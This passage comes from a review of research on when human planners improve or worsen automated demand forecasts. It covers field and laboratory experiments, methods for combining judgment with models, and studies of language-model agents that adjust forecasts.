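Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of information the algorithm lacked, and this finding most weakens the case for people. The forecasters appeared to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues instead. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) describes a pharmaceutical company over 15 years. Its managers believed they relied heavily on their forecasting software, but they produced most forecasts by overriding it, often making them less accurate. In four other companies, about a third of adjustments changed the forecast by less than 10%, which is too small a change to be a response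 to an event like a strike. Only 44% of forecasters in a survey reported checking whether their changes improved accuracy, and those who don't check have little chance of learning when to leave a forecast alone.

These averages could still hide valuable adjustments. If one adjustment in ten reflects real news, the other nine will dominate the average. Fildes and Goodwin report that planners often recorded their reasons in unintelligible shorthand, so researchers can't easily separate adjustments made for events such as a strike from routine tinkering.

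### Two field experiments with opposite results

Companies care more about profit than accuracy, and two field experiments measured profit directly. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied merchants at a car-parts retailer. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied a spare-parts chain.

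| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | the decisions of a data-driven tool | the forecasts that an inventory algorithm used |
| Effect on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where merchants raised profit | growth-stage products | mainly growth-stage and high-margin products |
| Where merchants lowered profit | mature and declining products | some lower-margin products |

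The most likely explanation for the reversal is what the merchants were able to change. An inventory algorithm adds a safety margin to the forecast when running short costs more than having stock left over. Suppose a missing crate costs a wholesaler three times as much as a leftover one. She should then load enough to meet demand on 75% of days, which is about 113 crates if the forecast is 100 with a standard deviation of 20. If she learns that a school fair will add 30 crates to demand and raises the forecast to 130, the algorithm loads about 143. If she uses the same information to override the algorithm and load her best guess of 130, she loses the safety margin and runs short on about half of such days.

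The mix of products explains less of the difference between the two experiments. Merchants helped with growth-stage products in both, but only 3% of the products in the 2025 experiment were at that stage. A rough calculation from the *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”* suggests that about 70% of the 2025 gain came from established products, on which merchants had lowered profit in the 2020 experiment.

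The two studies may also have differed in the quality of their algorithms and merchants, and a poor forecast leaves people more to correct. To settle the question, an experiment would have to randomly assign merchants to change either the forecast or the final decision, and neither study did this.

The appendix also examines how the adjustments improved accuracy. Let e be the error of the algorithm's forecast and a the merchant's adjustment. Then

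variance of the new error = var(e) + var(a) + 2 × cov(e,a)

Adjustments (a) add variance of their own, so they reduce the variance of the forecast error only if they offset the algorithm's error (e) strongly enough that cov(e,a) is below −var(a)/2. In the experiment, var(a) was 2,361 and cov(e,a) was −2,065, so the variance fell by about 1,770. The average adjustment was only 0.32 units, so the merchants weren't just correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

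Kesavan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that merchants have private information. Their evidence is stronger than what Fildes and colleagues found, but merchants could get the same result by correcting obvious errors in the forecasts. For example, a merchant who changes a forecast of 900 brake pads to 90 may know only that the shop has never sold 900.

The fifth of products with the highest gross margin in the previous year accounted for 97% of the total benefit from merchants' changes to the forecasts. Merchants nevertheless changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, and in two of the ten margin groups their changes clearly reduced profit. The company could probably have kept nearly all of the benefit by asking merchants to review only the top fifth, which it could have identified in advance.

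These experiments come closest to testing temporal change with growth-stage products, whose past sales are a poor guide to future sales. Merchants cut the average squared error, adjusted for the number of stores, from 5.98 to 2.35 for these products, but only from 2.26 to 2.25 for established products. Profit on high-margin established products still rose, which fits the conclusion of Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele that accuracy and profit need not improve together.

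Another study of stocking decisions also suggests caution with overrides. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues report that managers at an automotive parts retailer overrode a model's recommendation in 48% of decisions. In 38% of all decisions, the override was probably a mistake, so only about one override in five seems to have been right.

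Choi and colleagues conclude that human judgment is more useful for new products and volatile demand. But pressure from other people can make that judgment worse. Independent store owners wanted to hold less stock, and when managers overrode the model for those stores, 37% of the changes were downward, compared with 7% for company-owned stores, and the stocking decisions got worse.

### Do people help with new products?

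Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, came to the opposite conclusion about new products, defined as those less than six months old. They worked with a consumer-goods company that supplies a large Chinese online retailer. They randomly assigned 1,888 products to full automation, or to human intervention at either two or all six steps of the forecasting process. Fifteen experienced forecasters took part. The table gives the average error relative to actual demand.

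| Products and forecast horizon | Automation | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Involving people at all six steps roughly doubled the error for new products but halved it for long-term forecasts of established ones. Revilla and colleagues argue that forecasters mistake noise for a signal when a product has little history, and that their knowledge of a product's life cycle helps with longer forecasts.

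This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from the parts retailers. A merchant can estimate demand for a new brake pad from the number of cars that use it, while demand for a new shampoo depends more on taste. The result for new products is also imprecise. People were involved at all six steps for only 269 products, and about 27% of all products in the study were new, so the highest errors in the table are probably based on about 70 products.

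Revilla and colleagues compared human forecasters with a model that kept training on new data for 50 weeks, and few other experiments have done this. The 50 weeks ended in April 2020, just after the pandemic had disrupted Chinese shopping. The experiment could have been a good test of how people and an updated model handle a sudden change, but the researchers analysed only the last week. They can't show whether the forecasters' advantage on 13-week forecasts existed before the pandemic or came from knowing about it.

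### Stronger reactions to errors labelled as AI's

A planner's response to a bad forecast also depends on whether the company calls the system AI. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Planners generally lowered forecasts that ran too high and raised those that ran too low, and they made smaller changes as the system improved. But they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts were labelled AI. The laboratory experiments are better evidence for the label's effect, because the retailer changed the label and the method together.

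The stronger reaction is harmful after a one-off event, such as the brass-band festival, but it could speed up correction after a lasting change, such as the competitor's arrival. One of the researchers, John Aloysius, advises planners to step in only when they know of a special event that the system doesn't account for, such as a supplier's strike.

### Can people detect a change from the figures alone?

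The most direct tests come from laboratories, where researchers control when demand changes. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, gave participants artificial sales figures with two kinds of random shock. Temporary shocks, of typical size n, affected one period, while permanent shocks, of typical size c, moved the level of demand for good. The ideal rule corrects the forecast after each period by a share α of the latest error, as in incremental learning. The best share is

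α = 2 / (1 + sqrt(1 + 4/W)), where W = c²/n²

If demand never shifts, c and α are both 0, and the forecaster should dismiss every error as noise. If c is 40 and n is 10, α is 0.94, and the forecaster should move the forecast almost all the way to the latest figure. *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”* (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) repeated both conditions with 274 students at two universities.

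| Condition | Best α | Original participants | Dallas students | Michigan students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable demand (c = 0) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Shifting demand (c = 40) | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All three groups overreacted when demand was stable and underreacted when it shifted. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Massey and Wu had proposed an explanation they called system neglect, in which people respond mainly to the latest signal and pay too little attention to how changeable its source is.

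Overreaction is the more harmful mistake here. If the original participants had only applied their average weights, their typical error would have been about 11% above the best possible when demand was stable, but only 3% above it when demand shifted. Kremer and colleagues also found a larger loss in stable settings. A wholesaler who keeps adjusting her forecasts during an ordinary July may therefore lose more accuracy than one who responds slightly too slowly when demand keeps changing.

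Demand shifted in every period of that experiment, whereas O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1993), in *Judgemental forecasting in times of change*, tested occasional breaks, using ten series with five kinds of discontinuity and two levels of randomness. People did significantly worse than simple statistical models, both around the break and in the stable stretch after it, although many experts had expected them to do better around breaks. They kept changing their forecasts in response to random movements, especially when the series was noisy.

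These tests have two important limits. The ideal α depends on the true values of c and n, which a real program has to estimate. Participants also had only the figures, so they couldn't use knowledge of events such as strikes or new rules. The tests are therefore evidence against the idea that people have an intuitive sense of change, but they don't show whether knowing about such events helps.

Some experiments did supply news, with mixed results. Feddersen describes one in which students made good use of correct rumours about future movements and quickly identified false ones. In another, participants kept acting on rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time.

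### Combining people and programs

Feddersen also cites a study of five companies in which managers' forecasts explained, on average, 25% of the variation that the statistical model had not. Such averages suggest that people often have useful information but mix it with noise, so several methods try to filter out the noise.

The simplest approach is to correct the adjustments. Fildes and colleagues found that debiasing adjusted forecasts improved them. In a basic version, if the wholesaler's past upward adjustments averaged 20 crates but orders exceeded the model's forecast by an average of only 8, the program would keep 40% of each future increase.

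This rule works only while her habits stay the same. Once she learns about it, she might ask for 50 crates when she wants 20. The rule would also shrink a well-founded response to a strike as much as one based on a hunch, so the program should treat documented events separately.

A second approach gives the person's forecast a weight:

combined forecast = w × person's forecast + (1 − w) × model's forecast

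If the model's typical error is 10 crates, the person's is 20 and their errors are independent, the best weight w on the person's forecast is 0.2. The combined forecast has a typical error of about 9 crates, better than either alone. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) developed a method of this kind called human-guided learning, in which the algorithm uses human judgments during training and repeatedly revises the linear weights. In a laboratory experiment and a field study, it was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast, correcting their judgments statistically, averaging the two forecasts or feeding the judgments into the model as an input. It performed about as well as a related method, integrative judgment learning.

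Weights can also go out of date. If the competitor's arrival raises the model's typical error to 30 crates, the best w rises to 0.69. Keeping it at 0.2 would give a combined error of 24 crates instead of 17. A company that uses such a method needs to update the weights from recent errors, which brings the same delays and false alarms as any other adaptation.

When a change is planned, a person can adjust a model in advance. Suppose a new rule will cut a wholesaler's weekly demand from 100 crates to 70, and her model moves its estimate 30% of the way towards each new figure. If she subtracts 30 from its forecasts by hand, the first forecast is right, but the next two are 61 and 55 because the model is also adjusting to the lower demand and the change is counted twice. If she instead lowers the model's own estimate to 70, the forecasts stay at 70.

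*Level-adjusted exponential smoothing for modeling planned discontinuities* tested this approach on 20 series of Medicaid expenses in Virginia. The approach was more accurate than the alternatives at updating forecasts when the shift happened roughly as planned. Adjusting for a rule that never takes effect would leave the model at the wrong level.

Software can also show planners what a forecast already includes. Feddersen tested this with Walmart sales, displaying the trend, the weekly and yearly cycles and the effect of events as separate parts. Seeing the parts reduced harmful adjustments, but letting users change them produced the worst adjustments. Users were most satisfied with the version that did not show the parts.

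### Language models as forecast adjusters

A language-model agent can consult a calendar or a promotion plan for every product, which a small team can't. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built at the travel company Trip.com. The agent edits a copy of a forecast from TimesFM, a general forecasting model. The program blocks changes to past data and to the original forecast, and records the evidence for each edit.

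In one test, the agent forecast daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route where sales drop sharply during Spring Festival. The holiday moves with the lunar calendar, so the agent looked up the matching days in 2025 and used their sales as its forecast for 2026. Its average percentage error over the holiday was 33%, compared with 156% for Prophet, a standard forecasting program that had the holiday dates, and 263% for TimesFM alone.

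This is a large improvement, but the language model may have contributed little to it. A short program that copied last year's festival sales would have made nearly the same forecast, and Liao and colleagues did not include one in the comparison. Year-over-year labels also rely on comparing matching seasons.

Their other results were weaker. Over 126 days with four holidays, the agent was best on every holiday, but its average absolute error for the whole period was no better than Prophet's (186 against 183). When the agent could consult lessons from earlier weeks, its percentage error fell from 8.0% to 5.2% in one week and rose from 12.4% to 13.2% in another.

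*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) focuses on what such an agent should learn from its errors. If demand exceeds the forecast during a rainy promotion, the agent may have underestimated the effect of the promotion or overestimated that of the rain, and it can't tell which from the error alone. JudgeCast first labels the expected effect of each input, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and then chooses the size of the adjustment. Once the outcome is known, it generates alternative labels and tests which would have led to the best adjustment. It stores those labels only if that adjustment would have improved the original forecast.

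On seven datasets of electricity prices, electricity demand and shop sales, JudgeCast's squared error was on average 16.7% lower than that of the strongest competing method. The error depended on how the program built its memory. On the shop sales, squared error was 4.6 million with no memory, 7.3 million when the program stored the agent's original judgments that had helped, and 3.2 million with the full method.

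However, the main comparison left out a strong competitor. JudgeCast adjusts forecasts by Chronos-2, which received only past values of the series in that comparison. When Kwon and colleagues gave Chronos-2 the other inputs directly, it had lower squared errors than JudgeCast on both datasets tested (15.9 against 19.7 and 73 against 159). JudgeCast had lower errors on both only when one input was misaligned by 12 hours.

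That suggests some protection against faulty data. But Kwon and colleagues built the memory with the same fault in place, so the agent had already been exposed to it. In the main experiments, the memory also stayed fixed throughout the test period. Neither this study nor the one by Liao and colleagues compared its agent with human planners.

### What a fair comparison would need

No study described here compares people who have outside information with a well-updated model during a known change. In the laboratory tests, researchers controlled the change but didn't give participants outside information. People in the field studies had that information, but the results average over all their adjustments and don't identify when the relation between inputs and demand changed. The parts-retailer experiments also didn't compare merchants with different ways of updating the algorithm. When people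 beat a particular automated forecast, it may only mean that the company should have retrained the model.

The wholesaler could run a small version of the missing test. Each evening she would save three forecasts: one from a frozen model, one from a model updated with the latest orders, and the updated forecast with her own changes. She would write down the reason for each change before the orders arrived. After a season, she could compare the three forecasts' errors on days with a named event and on ordinary days. One season would contain few unusual events, so she would learn about her routine adjustments much sooner than about her response to a strike.

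For language models, there is even less evidence comparing people with automated adaptation. A user can tell a chatbot that a fact has changed, but the correction may fail, as when Gemini 3 dismissed genuine news articles as forgeries. A correction that works usually lasts only for that conversation. Correcting a source that the model retrieves helps every later user, if someone has verified the change.

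The ratings in the table describe how well the evidence supports each response over the alternative, not how large the benefit is.

| Situation | Better-supported response | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable season | Use an automated forecast that includes the season, and don't adjust it without new information | Fairly strong: Katok and colleagues replicated the overreaction to noise, and Fildes and colleagues found weak use of outside information |
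| Moved holiday | Match the forecast to the same days of earlier holidays, by a fixed rule or an agent, and have a person check it | Limited: the logic is sound, but Liao and colleagues tested one air route and no simple copying rule |
| Unprecedented event | Have an informed person change the forecast or the model's expected level, rather than the final order | Moderate for changing inputs, from the 2025 field experiment; weak for unprecedented events themselves, which no study isolated |
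| Slow drift | Update the model automatically from recent outcomes, and have people check samples and investigate causes | Moderate: updating works well when labels arrive quickly, and people underreact to shifting demand, but no field study compared the two |
| Changed fact | Have a person verify the change and enter it in a dated source that the language model consults | Moderate for looking facts up rather than retraining or editing the model; no direct comparison with users' corrections |
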